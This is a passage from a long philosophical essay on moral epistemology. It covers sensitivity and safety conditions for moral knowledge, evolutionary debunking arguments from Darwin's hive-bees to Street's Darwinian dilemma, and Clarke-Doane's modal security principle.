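1. You can't be absolutely certain that Judson invented the zipper. Perhaps the rival did, and the historians have made a mistake.
2. If that turned out to be so, the rival would be the inventor in the actual world, so your name "Julius" would refer to him.
3. You would still say "Julius invented the zipper if anyone did", but you would be expressing a true belief about the rival, not a false one about Judson.
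4. So you would not have the false belief, and your actual belief is both sensitive and safe.

Topey concludes that we have no reason to think a belief is true by accident just because it fails a modal test over metaphysically possible worlds, and that we should consult epistemically possible worlds instead. The zipper case supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that a belief can fail the test over metaphysically possible worlds without being true by accident. But a realist who appeals to necessity relies on a different claim, that a belief passing the test over those worlds is not true by accident, and the zipper case doesn't refute that.

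### Lucky beliefs in necessary truths

*Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths* (Collin 2018) describes Gullible Joe, who believes whatever he reads on a toy ball that answers questions when shaken. The ball happens to state only necessary truths, such as that water is H2O, although nobody designed it to be accurate. Joe's belief about water could not have been false, but he is plainly right by luck.

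Collin proposed a similar solution before Topey did. It replaces metaphysically possible worlds with scenarios that the believer has not ruled out a priori, meaning without relying on experience. A scenario is a description of how things might be, so it can describe water as having some other composition. In the nearest scenario in which water isn't H2O, Joe's ball still gives the same answer, so his belief is insensitive. Someone who learned the formula from a good chemistry textbook has a sensitive belief, because if water had turned out to be something else, chemists would have found out and the textbook would give a different formula.

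Topey makes a similar point about justification in a later paper, *Pragmatic Accounts of Justification, Epistemic Analyticity, and Other Routes to Easy Knowledge*. Suppose you read in today's newspaper that every glucose molecule contains twelve hydrogen atoms, and then get strong evidence that it is a novelty newspaper. Unless you have other grounds for the claim, you should stop believing it, even if you are convinced that glucose has its composition necessarily, because you might still have the wrong number. Topey's general principle is that nobody can reasonably keep a belief while accepting that, if it is true, this is only a lucky coincidence.

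### What happens to moral principles

Under this proposal the realist can no longer pass the sensitivity test just by pointing out that moral principles are necessary. She believes that killing for fun is wrong but isn't absolutely certain of it, so there is an epistemically possible world in which it is not wrong, even if there is no metaphysically possible one. Her belief then fails the test for the same reason it did when we included impossible worlds. In the nearest world where killing for fun is not wrong, she would still believe that it is.

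After the argument about impossible worlds, the realist could still ask why she should care about worlds that could not exist. Topey answers that she cannot be certain that none of them is her own. This answer also avoids Williamson's defence of the standard account, which Williamson says concerns only non-epistemic readings of conditionals.

Sharon Berry has objected to arguments that use impossible worlds because nobody has worked out how to compare those worlds for similarity. Topey replies that nobody has fully done this for possible worlds either. If a realm of facts has no contact with anything causal, then on any reasonable measure the nearest worlds in which those facts differ are physically like ours. This seems right about non-natural moral facts, and at this step the non-naturalist's own theory counts against her.

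Topey's argument needs only the claim that the realist could be mistaken, and the realist can accept this while being extremely confident that she isn't. This is much weaker than the claim that her moral beliefs are improbable relative to our evidence. Clarke-Doane complained that a critic who made the stronger claim would be assuming the conclusion she was arguing for.

### How certain is absolutely certain?

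Topey thinks that rational people are not absolutely certain of anything. Christopher Peacocke argued that there could always be evidence that would make it rational to think we had made a mistake in a proof. Topey extends this argument to the law that everything is identical to itself.

A person's knowledge of her own experience is a possible exception, and it forces Topey to loosen the definition. Suppose the patient lies still, and the doctor reasons that if he had taken arsenic, she would have the experience of seeing him convulse. She doesn't, so he didn't take any. This is good reasoning, but it requires her to consider a world in which her experience is different, even if she is certain what her experience is. Topey therefore counts a world as epistemically possible unless the person has definitively ruled it out a priori. The doctor knows by introspection, not a priori, that she isn't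 seeing convulsions, so a world in which she sees them still counts as possible.

The word "definitively" matters a lot in ethics. Collin says only that the person must not have ruled the scenario out a priori. His example is 56 × 83 = 4,648. If you got the answer by flipping a coin, it is still possible for you that the product is 4,642, so you were lucky. Presumably you can rule that out by doing the multiplication. A realist might then claim to have ruled out the permissibility of killing for fun by thinking carefully about it. If she has, there are again no relevant worlds in which her principle is false, and her belief is trivially sensitive. Topey blocks this reply, because careful thought doesn't make anyone infallible.

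The drawback is that worlds with different arithmetic still count as possible even for someone who did the multiplication correctly. Topey accepts this. He argues against platonism about numbers as well as moral realism, and he thinks that anyone who wants to keep her arithmetical beliefs should give up the view that numbers are independent of our minds and cause nothing. A critic can't consistently use the test against non-naturalists and exempt platonists.

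Some readers will feel they can't make sense of killing for fun turning out to be permissible. Gary Ebbs holds that if someone can't specify how a belief may be false, its falsehood isn't epistemically possible for her, even if she admits she might one day revise it. Topey doubts this, and adds that platonists can easily specify how they might be wrong, since there may be no abstract objects. A non-naturalist can do the same by describing the error theorist's world, in which nothing is right or wrong.

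### Cars again

The belief that atoms arranged car-wise compose a car also fails the test, because we can't be absolutely certain that van Inwagen is wrong. So Clarke-Doane's objection that such a test would make us give up our everyday belief in cars still needs an answer.

Topey responds with a dilemma, using Clarke-Doane's later example of a piece of paper. Your belief that you are looking at a piece of paper is either true as long as there are particles arranged paper-wise, or it requires something more. If it requires nothing more, you are responding to everything that makes it true. If it requires more, you are taking a side in a metaphysical dispute that you can't settle by looking, and he thinks scepticism about your belief is then acceptable. He finds it overwhelmingly plausible that everyday beliefs require nothing more.

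A non-naturalist can't say the same about her moral beliefs. If the truth of her belief that killing for fun is wrong required nothing beyond the suffering and death such killing causes, it would consist in natural facts, which she denies. Topey's dilemma therefore explains why cars and wrongness differ, if he is right about what we ordinarily mean by "car" and "paper". Those who think that everyday talk does commit us to composite objects have to abandon the test, doubt that there are cars, or follow Korman, who argued in a 2015 book that our beliefs about objects do respond to the facts about composition.

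### Repairing sensitivity

Topey left the repair of simple sensitivity to *Saving Sensitivity*. That paper explains how a belief like that of White's juror can inherit its responsiveness, and it also deals with beliefs that are sensitive but true by luck.

In Saul Kripke's example, all the real barns in a region are red, and people have put up many papier-mâché fakes, all of them green. You see a real barn. If it had not been there, a green fake would have stood in its place and you would still have believed that you saw a barn, so that belief is insensitive. But your belief that you see a *red* barn is sensitive, because you would not have taken a green fake for a red barn. It would be odd if you were right by luck that there is a barn but not by luck that there is a red one. The second belief responds to the colour of the building, not to whether the building is real.

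Topey therefore proposes that a belief is true by more than luck if and only if it meets one of two conditions:

1. For each separate thing that the belief requires of the world, the person would not have held the belief if that thing had been otherwise.
2. The person has another belief that is true by more than luck and whose truth is sufficient for the truth of this one, and she takes her grounds for that belief to support this one too.

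"Sufficient" here means that the truth of one belief requires nothing more of the world than the truth of the other.

This affects everyday moral verdicts too, such as Dan's belief that he has to meet Dustin, which passed the simple test. On the non-naturalist's view, that belief is true only if Dan made his promise (or there is something else that would oblige him) and such things create obligations. He responds to his promise, as you respond to the barn's colour. But if promises created no obligations, he would still believe that he had to go, so his belief fails the first condition. It doesn't meet the second condition through his belief that he promised, because for a non-naturalist an obligation is something over and above a promise. So if we adopt both of Topey's proposals, the verdicts fail along with the principles.

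Topey claims that the new condition has no counterexamples, but Ernie's rubbish bag looks like one. Ernie's belief that the bag is in the basement is insensitive, and nothing he sensitively believes guarantees that it got there, since even a reliable chute can jam. Topey later treats beliefs based on past regularities separately. Ernie's belief that the chute works in some regular way responds to the facts, and the bag arrives in the vast majority of the possibilities this leaves open, so he is not picking one possibility out of many. This is a sensible account of Ernie's belief, but it suggests that the condition in *Saving Sensitivity* is too strict as stated.

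In *Sensitivity Actually*, Blome-Tillmann argues that anyone who strengthens sensitivity to handle necessary truths has to bring in safety. Topey and Collin instead change which worlds count.

### Can safety do the job?

Topey's result is less clear for safety, because it depends on how near we take the worlds with different moral facts to be, as with Rosen's moral laws. Topey leaves this open, but he thinks sensitivity captures the worry better. In the later paper he supports this with the example of a lottery that conspirators have rigged so thoroughly that the result could not easily have been different. You read in a newspaper that Shirley won, and you were bound to read that newspaper. If you then learn that it is a novelty newspaper, you should stop believing that she won, even though, if she did win, you could not easily have been wrong about it.

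Clarke-Doane and Baras could reply that your belief is unsafe on their full definition, since the same newspaper would have misled you about similar matters, such as last week's lottery. But this reply doesn't work for Gullible Joe, whose ball states only necessary truths. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) likewise argues that Pritchard's version of safety, which covers everything the believer might have come to believe on the same basis, still has a problem with necessary truths.

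Collin measures how far an epistemically possible scenario is from a partial description of the world, which specifies only how the person formed the belief. A scenario that contradicts the description is further away, but one that fills a gap in it is not. The description of Joe shaking his ball leaves open what water is made of, so scenarios in which it isn't H2O are near, and his belief is unsafe. If distance were measured from our world as a whole, his belief would seem safe, because a scenario in which the oceans consist of something else is very unlike it.

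For a moral belief, the description would cover the believer's upbringing, her feelings and the evolution of her species. A non-naturalist agrees that none of this depends on whether killing for fun is wrong. Scenarios in which it is permissible would then be near, and her belief that it is wrong would be unsafe even if evolution had made that belief inevitable. But this result depends heavily on what the description includes. If the description of someone looking at a tree mentions only her visual experience, scenarios in which she is dreaming are also near, and her belief that there is a tree is unsafe. If it mentions light reflected from the tree, her belief can't be false. Collin needs a description between these two, and a realist can fairly ask for a rule for choosing one before accepting that her moral beliefs are unsafe.

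## Darwin's hive-bees: could we easily have had other moral beliefs?

Topey and Collin ask what happens in scenarios where the moral truths are different. A belief can also fail the safety test if the truths stay the same but people could easily have believed something else. The best-known example comes from Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours, but he did not expect every such animal to acquire the same one. If people lived under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he thought, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees kill the drones, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

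On Darwin's account of conscience, an animal sometimes gives in to a passing impulse and neglects a more lasting social instinct. When it remembers this, it feels dissatisfied or even miserable. So a bee with a human mind that spared its brother in a moment of affection would come to think it ought to have killed him.

Henry Sidgwick replied that a "superior bee" would look for a milder way to limit the population. If he was right, intelligent creatures might arrive at similar moral views from different starting points, which would help the realist. Darwin doubted Sidgwick's claim because he believed that many human societies had limited their numbers by killing baby girls.

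### Lions, bonobos and a drifting boat

Street (2006) offers similar thought experiments in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. If we had evolved more like lions, men would often feel called on to kill children who were not their own, and the mothers would not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like bonobos, we would think sex appropriate with many more partners and on many more occasions. If we had evolved more like social insects, we would value our own survival only as far as it served the community.

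These examples support Street's premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Street finds more evidence in judgements that are common across cultures, for example that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, or that we have reason to return a kindness. We could have believed the reverse without contradicting ourselves, but creatures who preferred strangers to their own children, or repaid kindness with harm, would have left few descendants.

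Street argues that if selection has no relation to moral truth, then letting it shape our judgements was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by chance. Street thinks such luck is extremely unlikely because so many different evaluative judgements are logically possible.

But we can't infer how many judgements we could easily have made from how many are logically possible. If the wind in that part of the ocean always blew towards Bermuda, a drifting boat would get there every time, even though the wind didn't depend on where the sailors wanted to go.

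Clarke-Doane draws a similar distinction when he discusses Michael Ruse, who wrote that if evolution had taken another path, we might approve of what we now find horrific. If Ruse means only that such beliefs would have been false, the realist agrees, since she thinks moral truths don't depend on what we believe. His remark is an objection to her only if we could easily have had those other beliefs.

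### How the debunker's story might help the realist

Clarke-Doane argues that we could not easily have had them, at least when it comes to our "core" moral beliefs, the widely held ones that selection most plainly favoured:

1. Assume that our core moral beliefs are true, as the reliability challenge allows.
2. If the basic moral principles are necessary, they could not easily have been different. So our core beliefs could not easily have become false while we went on holding them.
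3. Creatures who thought it good to kill their offspring would have passed on fewer genes than creatures who thought as we do. So we could not easily have come to believe that, and the same goes for other beliefs that would have harmed our ancestors' chances.
4. Since neither the truths nor our beliefs could easily have been different, we could not easily have had false core beliefs. Our core beliefs are therefore safe.

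This argument doesn't depend on any moral fact having affected anyone. The evidence that we could not easily have had other core beliefs comes from the debunkers themselves. The more strongly selection favoured caring for one's children, the better it explains why people think they should do so, whether or not that belief is true, and the harder it is to maintain that we could easily have thought otherwise. So a critic can't get much support from both Street's list of common judgements and Darwin's hive-bees when challenging the same belief.

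Street might answer that she was asking why our moral beliefs match the moral truths, not how easily they could have failed to match. If the wind always blows towards Bermuda, a drifting boat is certain to arrive there, but it may still seem a happy accident that the wind blows there and not towards Greenland. Likewise, a belief can be safe without an explanation of why it matches the truth. Enoch tried to supply that explanation with the premise that survival is good.

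### From core beliefs to a moral theory

Clarke-Doane admits that showing our core moral beliefs to be safe falls far short of showing that our moral beliefs in general are safe. To close a similar gap in mathematics, he suggests that mathematicians' theories best systematise the core beliefs that evolution made inevitable. If this way of choosing theories is safe, as anyone who trusts science presumably accepts, then belief in the theories is safe too. He adds that if the core beliefs don't single out a theory, the realist shouldn't accept one, which he says is why platonists typically take no side on the continuum hypothesis.

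A moral realist could argue in the same way. She starts from the belief that her own child's suffering is bad, notices that it would be just as painful if the child were someone else's, and infers that suffering is bad whoever it happens to. Someone else might start from the same core beliefs but give more weight to the belief that we owe more to our own children. He concludes that obligations come from ties of family and friendship, and that strangers have little claim on him. Both have tried to find the theory that best fits what they already believed.

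Philosophers with much the same upbringing have used this method and become utilitarians, Kantians and defenders of many other theories. So it could easily have led any of them to a different theory. If a realist follows Clarke-Doane's advice about the continuum hypothesis, she should take no side where the core beliefs leave the matter open. This position is consistent, but she might have to give up her views on what rich countries owe to poor ones, or on whether to eat meat.

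Street also objects to relying on reflection because people who reflect on their values can only test some of them against others. If most of the values they began with are mistaken, they will mostly be testing mistaken values against other mistaken values. This doesn't trouble a realist who is entitled to assume that her core beliefs are true, because she can test her other beliefs against those. But true core beliefs may not settle very much.

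### How near is the hive?

The argument that our core beliefs are safe fails if evolution could easily have given us different ones. The hive-bees are poor evidence that it could have. Darwin called them "an extreme case", and their ancestors diverged from ours more than 500 million years ago. People would live as bees do only in a world very different from ours, where one woman in each community bore nearly all the children while thousands of her daughters worked for her.

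Bonobos are much closer relatives of ours than hive-bees, and a world in which we had evolved more like them is presumably nearer. Our attitude to sex would be different in that world, but we would still feel the same about feeding our children.

A critic can find other moral beliefs without going back so far. Jared Warren, whom Topey quotes, argued in 2017 that selection pressures are "too coarse-grained" to ensure that we have the same beliefs, or even the same core beliefs, in all nearby worlds. Selection favors a parent who feeds her children, but it makes little difference whether she thinks she owes this to them or to her ancestors, or simply loves them and never thinks about duty.

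Street thinks that selection worked directly on unreflective tendencies, like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its young. Whether someone accepts an explicit judgement, such as that we should help those who help us, probably depends much more on culture and upbringing than on genes. So even if evolution made certain feelings inevitable, it might not have made our moral beliefs inevitable.

Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong centred their reply to Clarke-Doane's *Morality and Mathematics* on the argument that cultural selection could have produced moral codes that differ from ours. Cultural selection works on customs rather than genes. People copy the rules of their group and punish those who break them, and a group whose rules hold it together tends to grow or to attract imitators.

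Many sets of rules can hold a group together. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, proposes that norms of fairness evolved to select one of an "infinity of efficient equilibria" in the repeated dealings of our prehuman ancestors. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning while everyone else keeps to it, such as driving on the left. Hunters might divide a kill equally, or give the largest share to whoever made it, and either custom could last. If selection favoured having some rule but not any particular one, small accidents could have determined which rule people came to think fair.

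Max Barkhausen argued in 2016 that moral evolution was contingent enough to create a reliability problem even for realists who think moral facts are natural facts. Such realists can say moral facts have effects, but they still have to explain why people didn't end up with one of the other moralities that history might have produced.

The realist can reply that people with different customs may share the same principles. Someone who drives on the left in London and on the right in Paris has not changed her mind about road safety. Likewise, two groups that divide meat differently may both believe that people should keep to the arrangement others rely on. If so, each group could be right about its own obligations, just as Dan is obliged to go to lunch and someone who declined the invitation isn't. Cultural variety threatens the safety of our belief in a principle only if people could easily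 have accepted a conflicting principle, and not just different rules for applying the same one.

Selection also may not explain morality in the way this debate assumes. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical objections to the hypotheses that Street and Richard Joyce rely on, and Street describes the evolutionary premise as speculative. A realist who accepts these objections can worry less about Street's argument, but she also loses her best reason for thinking that our core beliefs were inevitable. She then needs another explanation of why we could not easily have had different ones.

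### Children and strangers

Even if selection made some moral beliefs inevitable, it probably left others less fixed. The belief that parents should look after their children is about as stable as a moral belief could be. Parents have very strong feelings for their children, and children need care for so long that any society which taught parents not to look after them would soon die out.

It is less clear why our beliefs about people outside our own group couldn't easily have been different. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, describes recent empirical work suggesting that our moral sense evolved chiefly to promote cooperation within small tribes. That would explain why people everywhere think they should help their neighbours, but not why anyone would think the same about foreigners, since a tribe might have gained by robbing them.

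The history of slavery fits this picture. Many societies in which parents cherished their children also kept slaves, and Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature. Opposition to slavery became widespread only in the last few centuries. If politics and perhaps a few wars had gone differently, most people could still accept slavery today, even with the same evolutionary history.

This matters because realists often use slavery as an example, saying that it would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it. The example is persuasive because so many people did approve, but the same history suggests that we could easily have approved too. The realist's belief that she should feed her children is probably safe, but few people would dispute that. Clarke-Doane's argument helps her least with her beliefs about slaves, foreigners and animals.

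The realist might hope to extend her core beliefs to strangers by reasoning, as she did with suffering. Perhaps anyone who thinks hard enough about why it is wrong to enslave a neighbour will see that it is also wrong to enslave a foreigner. But Aristotle thought hard about slavery and still defended enslaving foreigners. Sidgwick's claim that a superior bee would arrive at a milder morality is only a hope until someone explains why reflection would lead there.

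### Parakeets

Topey thinks that a critic of realism shouldn't rely on other moral beliefs we might have had. Suppose you believe, with good reason, that parakeets exist. You then discover that you could very easily have denied it, because in many nearby worlds you fall for conspiracy theories about birds or demand far more evidence than is reasonable. But nothing suggests that you would believe in parakeets if there weren't any. You have learned that you are too inclined to doubt that parakeets exist, and this doesn't give you a reason to start doubting it now.

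On this view the hive-bees, who don't accept that it is wrong to kill one's brother, are like people who deny that there are parakeets. If killing one's brother is wrong in every possible world, no one in any possible world falsely believes that it is wrong. The only possible error is to deny that it is wrong, and Topey argues that this kind of error can't undermine our belief.

Clarke-Doane and Baras's full definition of safety gives a different result, because it counts any false belief on the same question. "There are no parakeets" is a false belief about whether there are parakeets, so if you would have reached it by the same method, your actual belief is unsafe. Topey's judgement about the example seems better than the result this definition gives, because someone who learns only that she might have been too sceptical has no reason to become more sceptical.

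Other cases are less one-sided. Suppose that your society condemns eating dogs and permits eating pigs, and that a small change in its history would have reversed this. Suppose also that your society is right, and that only eating dogs is wrong. In the near world with the other history, you would deny that eating dogs is wrong, which is like denying that there are parakeets. But you would also believe that eating pigs is wrong, and so condemn something innocent. Your way of forming beliefs about which animals to eat is therefore not just too slow to condemn. It picks out one animal or the other depending on historical accidents, and learning this should shake your confidence about dogs. (It need not do so if the difference reflects circumstances, for instance if people in your society keep dogs as companions and owe them loyalty for that reason.)

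The hive-bees also make errors of both kinds, since they think it wrong to spare a brother and not wrong to kill him. So the parakeets don't show that we can ignore the bees. A better reason to ignore them is that their world is so remote from ours.

Topey can agree that you should lose confidence that eating dogs is wrong, but for a different reason. You can't be certain that it's wrong, and if it turned out not to be, you would still have learned to condemn it. That makes your belief insensitive, whatever you might have believed about pigs. On this account, the other moral codes people might have adopted are evidence that a belief doesn't respond to the facts, but they don't undermine it by themselves.

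Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, argues that evolutionary explanations can undermine our moral beliefs insofar as they show that our outlook reflects arbitrary contingencies in our species' ancestry. He criticises the popular arguments that rely instead on the irrelevance of moral facts to natural selection. He connects the argument from contingency with the question of how we should respond to people who disagree with us.

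The comparison with disagreement helps explain why the parakeet case seems harmless. You can say what is wrong with the version of you who denies that parakeets exist, since he believed a conspiracy theory. You can't always do this for a version of you who grew up with different moral views. If all you can say is that he is wrong about slavery, he can say the same about you. The reliability challenge lets the realist assume that she is right, but if two witnesses contradicted each other, she would not be satisfied with assuming that one was right only because she had met that witness first.

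### Which method?

Safety holds the believer's method fixed. Clarke-Doane sets aside the question of how to describe that method, because he wants to show that moral beliefs could be safe without moral facts explaining them. A realist who wants to show that her own beliefs actually are safe has to answer that question.

Take Hannah, who grows up in Philadelphia in the 1830s in a family of abolitionists and believes that slavery is wrong. Shortly before her birth, her father nearly accepted a job in Charleston, where almost everyone she knew would have defended slavery. This world is very near. Whether it makes her belief unsafe depends on what we take her method to be:

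| Her method | What happens in Charleston | Is her belief safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Believing what the people around her believe | She uses the same method and accepts slavery | No |
| Believing what her abolitionist neighbours believe | She can't use this method, since she has no such neighbours | Yes |
| Thinking carefully about what slaves suffer | She may never do so, and if she does, she may condemn slavery | Unclear |

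Someone in Charleston who thought carefully could have come to oppose slavery. Sarah and Angelina Grimké grew up there in a slaveholding family and became well-known abolitionists, but few of their neighbours followed them.

Dunaway (2016), in *Realism, Meta-semantics, and Risk*, treats a different upbringing as a different process of forming beliefs. Suppose you see a friend walk past your office and believe that he is in town. If your door had been closed, you would have believed that he was at home in another city. You still know that he is in town, because you would have formed the false belief in a different way. Dunaway thinks the same is true of someone who witnesses a murder and sees that it is wrong. Even if she could easily have grown up with a moral outlook on which it was acceptable, she would not have formed that belief by a process much like her actual one. Dunaway leaves open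 how many of our moral beliefs this reply protects.

The reply works well for the friend in town, since seeing someone is a good way to find out where he is. It is less convincing when the two processes differ only in what they teach. Suppose a village draws lots to decide whether its children will learn that slavery is wrong or that it is permissible, and Hannah's year learns that it is wrong. If her method is to believe the lesson this draw produced, she could not easily have gone wrong by using it, so her belief is safe. But she is right by luck. The realist needs to describe the difference between good and bad upbringings by something other than the truth of what they teach.

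We face the same choice about how to describe our method when we compare whole species. If our method is to rely on human moral feelings, the hive-bees use a different method and don't threaten the safety of our beliefs, however close a possibility they are. If our method is to rely on whatever moral feelings natural selection has produced, the hive-bees use it too, and our beliefs are safe only if the hive-bees are a remote possibility.

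### A change in what "ought" means

Dunaway describes another risk, which would remain even if nobody could easily have had a different moral outlook. It concerns the meaning of words like "ought". According to Dunaway, moral realists think that obligation is a highly fundamental property, more like having an electric charge than like being a salad. On a view inspired by David Lewis's work, fundamental properties are "reference magnets", so a word can refer to one of them even if people don't apply it quite correctly. If a community uses "gold" for gold and also for some pieces of iron pyrite, the word still refers to gold, and the community is mistaken about the pyrite. But a community that uses "salad" for couscous dishes is just using the word more broadly, not making a mistake.

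If obligation is a reference magnet, two communities that disagree about what people ought to do are still talking about the same thing, as realists want. But if a community's use of "ought" changed enough, the word would come to refer to something else.

Suppose Alice ought to give a tenth of her income to charity, and you believe she ought to. The people around you then start to say that someone "ought" to do something only if a typical person could do it without great distress, and a typical person couldn't give away that much without great distress. What your words mean depends partly on how others use them. So when you keep saying "Alice ought to give a tenth of her income", you now express a false belief, although you haven't changed your mind about anything. If this could easily have happened, your actual belief is at risk of being false, and you don't know that Alice ought to give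 the money.

Dunaway thinks that whether this risk is real depends on how far our use of "ought" is from the point at which its meaning would change. If it is near that point, we have no moral knowledge, but if it is further away, we may have some, even if we could easily have been nearer. In the same way, someone who goes to a party where she might bet ten dollars has not yet put ten dollars at risk.

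But your belief that you *know* that Alice ought to give the money can be at risk of being false even when your belief that she ought to give it isn't. Suppose that our use of "ought" is far enough from the point of change for you to know that she ought to, but could easily have been closer. If it had been closer, you would not have known this, but you would still have believed that you did. Dunaway tentatively concludes that a realist might have moral knowledge without ever being in a position to know that she has it.

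The word "ever" seems too strong. If our use of "ought" were even further from the point where its meaning would change, it could not easily have come close to that point, and by the same reasoning you could know that you know. The problem also extends beyond morality. "Gold" is tied to a magnet on the same account, and its meaning would also change if people used it differently enough, but few philosophers would conclude that a jeweller can never know that she knows a ring is gold.

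## The stuck computer: the modal security principle

To show that her moral beliefs are safe, a realist has to describe her method of forming them and decide which other societies and species are near enough to count. Clarke-Doane has proposed a principle, modal security, that would let her do less. If it is true, she can keep a moral belief that was justified to begin with until she gets evidence that the belief is false, or evidence that gives her reason to doubt that it is safe or sensitive. She doesn't have to prove that it is safe or sensitive. Instead, the critic has to point to something we have learned and explain why it should make us doubt that it is.

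### Three versions

In 2015 Clarke-Doane stated the principle for whole subjects, such as morality or mathematics, holding that information can't undermine our beliefs about a subject unless it gives us some reason to think that those beliefs are not both safe and sensitive. He meant this to cover rebutting evidence too. If you learn that tonight's concert is off, you have reason to think that your belief that it will take place is false, and a false belief can't be safe.

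Clarke-Doane's 2016 version adds the word "by". If information undermines all our beliefs of some kind, it does so *by* giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. Without that word, the principle would rule out very little. Suppose a critic thinks our moral beliefs are undermined simply because moral facts don't explain them. She will say that we should no longer be confident that they are true. But then we should no longer be confident that they are safe either, since false beliefs aren't safe. So she could accept the principle without "by" and still tell us to give up our moral beliefs. With "by", she has to show that our moral beliefs are undermined because we have reason to doubt their safety or sensitivity.

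The 2016 version also requires only a reason to doubt, whereas the earlier one required a reason to believe the opposite. You can have reason to doubt that a stranger is honest without having reason to think he is a liar, so evidence can meet the new condition more easily.

Clarke-Doane and Baras examine a simpler version, on which evidence that undermines our belief that p gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. This version covers only undermining evidence. Because it applies to one belief at a time, nobody has to say which beliefs make up a kind. But it also omits the word "by", which causes trouble later.

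All three versions state a necessary condition. None implies that every reason to doubt a belief's safety undermines it.

### Why accept it?

Evidence that undermines a belief without giving reason to think it false presumably shows that the belief lacks something important. Clarke-Doane and Baras point out that safety and sensitivity are among the most important features philosophers have identified in work on knowledge. They also suggest that evidence can't take away your justification for a belief if it gives you no reason to doubt that the belief meets the conditions for knowledge. So if a justified true belief that is safe and sensitive is always knowledge, evidence can take away a belief's justification only by casting doubt on its truth, safety or sensitivity.

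This link is the converse of Lutz's principle about how people lose justification. Clarke-Doane and Baras also need it to be true that knowledge requires only justified true belief, safety and sensitivity. Korman and Locke point out that safety and sensitivity could be important features of a belief without being the only important ones.

*Debunking Epistemic Achievement and Undermining Defeat* (2022) exploits this gap by arguing that if knowledge is an achievement, new information can undermine a belief without giving any reason to doubt that it is sensitive or safe. An example of Pritchard's shows how a belief can be safe without being an achievement. Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the heating so that the room always matches the reading. Temp can't easily go wrong, yet he deserves no credit for being right,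 and many philosophers deny that he knows the temperature. But if Temp learned the whole story, he would have an excellent reason to go on trusting the thermometer. So even if knowledge is an achievement, you can learn that your belief isn't one and still be justified in holding it.

The other motive for modal security is that it fits clear cases of undermining. If you learn that you took the pill that produces belief or disbelief at random, for instance, you have reason to doubt that your belief is safe. In other cases the threat is to sensitivity. Suppose Tom thinks he drives better than most people, and then learns that he is so vain that he would think so however badly he drove. He now has reason to doubt that his belief is sensitive, though he has gained no evidence that he drives badly.

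Korman and Locke accept that these cases fit, but note that the fit doesn't show that safety and sensitivity explain them. Someone who thinks moral beliefs need an explanatory link to the facts can say that the pill and Tom's vanity break that link.

Clarke-Doane's 2015 paper contains a simpler thought, which I find the most persuasive of the three. Suppose we have good reason to think that our beliefs were almost bound to be true, and then learn something that doesn't undermine this judgement. I see little reason to give the beliefs up.

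### Harman's point

Debunkers build on Harman's view that we don't need moral facts to explain people's moral judgements. Clarke-Doane and Baras use "Harman's Thesis" for the claim that the best explanation of why we have our moral beliefs does not imply that those beliefs are true. A historian can explain why most people now think slavery is wrong by describing campaigns, wars and changes in feeling, without adding that slavery *is* wrong. According to Joyce and other debunkers, learning that Harman's Thesis is true undermines our moral beliefs.

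Clarke-Doane and Baras grant Harman's point for the sake of argument and ask how it could have that effect:

1. Harman's point is not evidence that our moral beliefs are false, as debunkers agree. So if it gives us reason to doubt that they are safe and sensitive, it must give us reason to doubt that they would be so *even if they were true*.
2. It has no bearing on whether the basic moral principles could easily have been different.
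3. Nor does it give us reason to think that we could easily have had other moral beliefs. Debunkers themselves often suggest that evolution made some of our moral beliefs inevitable.
4. So it gives us no reason to doubt that our moral beliefs are safe.
5. It gives us no reason to doubt that they are sensitive either, given Clarke-Doane's earlier arguments about cars and about Hitler's wickedness.
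6. If modal security is true, it follows that Harman's point does not undermine our moral beliefs.

Steps 2 and 3 are central to the argument, and they seem right. Whether an explanation of a belief implies that the belief is true is a separate question from whether things could easily have gone differently. Hannah, the abolitionist's daughter, has some reason to worry when she learns that her father nearly took a job in Charleston. She would have just as much reason to worry if her informant added that slavery is wrong. It would be reassuring to learn instead that her family had opposed slavery for five generations and would never have moved south, although this doesn't imply that they were right.

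An explanation can also imply that a belief is true without making it safe. Logical truths follow from anything, so any explanation of a belief in a logical truth implies that the belief is true. Suppose you believe some complicated logical truth because an authority told you it was true, and the authority decided what to tell you by flipping a coin. The explanation of your belief implies that it is true, but you could easily have believed the opposite.

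Clarke-Doane and Baras acknowledge that the argument has limits. If an omniscient and benevolent being told you that your moral beliefs are unsafe if Harman is right, finding out that Harman is right would undermine those beliefs. What a piece of information gives you reason to doubt depends on what else you know. Clarke-Doane also allows that a cultural history of our moral beliefs could undermine them by showing that we might easily have had different ones.

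So modal security protects the realist only from critics who think our moral beliefs are undermined simply because moral facts play no part in explaining them. According to Clarke-Doane and Baras, these critics increasingly respond by rejecting the principle. Modal security doesn't protect her from someone who argues that most people would still accept slavery if a few wars had gone differently, because that argument directly challenges the safety of our moral beliefs.

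### Sara and Morris

To refute modal security, a critic needs a case in which evidence undermines a belief without giving any reason to doubt the belief's safety or sensitivity. Clarke-Doane and Baras construct several themselves.

Sara has always thought that incest is wrong, even if the couple use contraception and nobody is hurt. During an ethics course she realises that she can't think of any reason to believe this, and she stops believing it. That seems sensible, even though she hasn't thought about possible worlds. Defenders of the modal security principle reply that believing things for no reason is a very unsafe way to form beliefs, so she has found a reason to doubt her belief's safety, whether or not she would put it that way.

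They also distinguish getting evidence that undermines a belief from losing the grounds for it. Perhaps Sara's justification for the claim about incest was simply that it seemed true to her. If it stops seeming true, she loses her grounds without getting any new evidence. Someone who forgets where she read a statistic may lose her justification in the same way. Modal security concerns new evidence, so these cases don't count against it.

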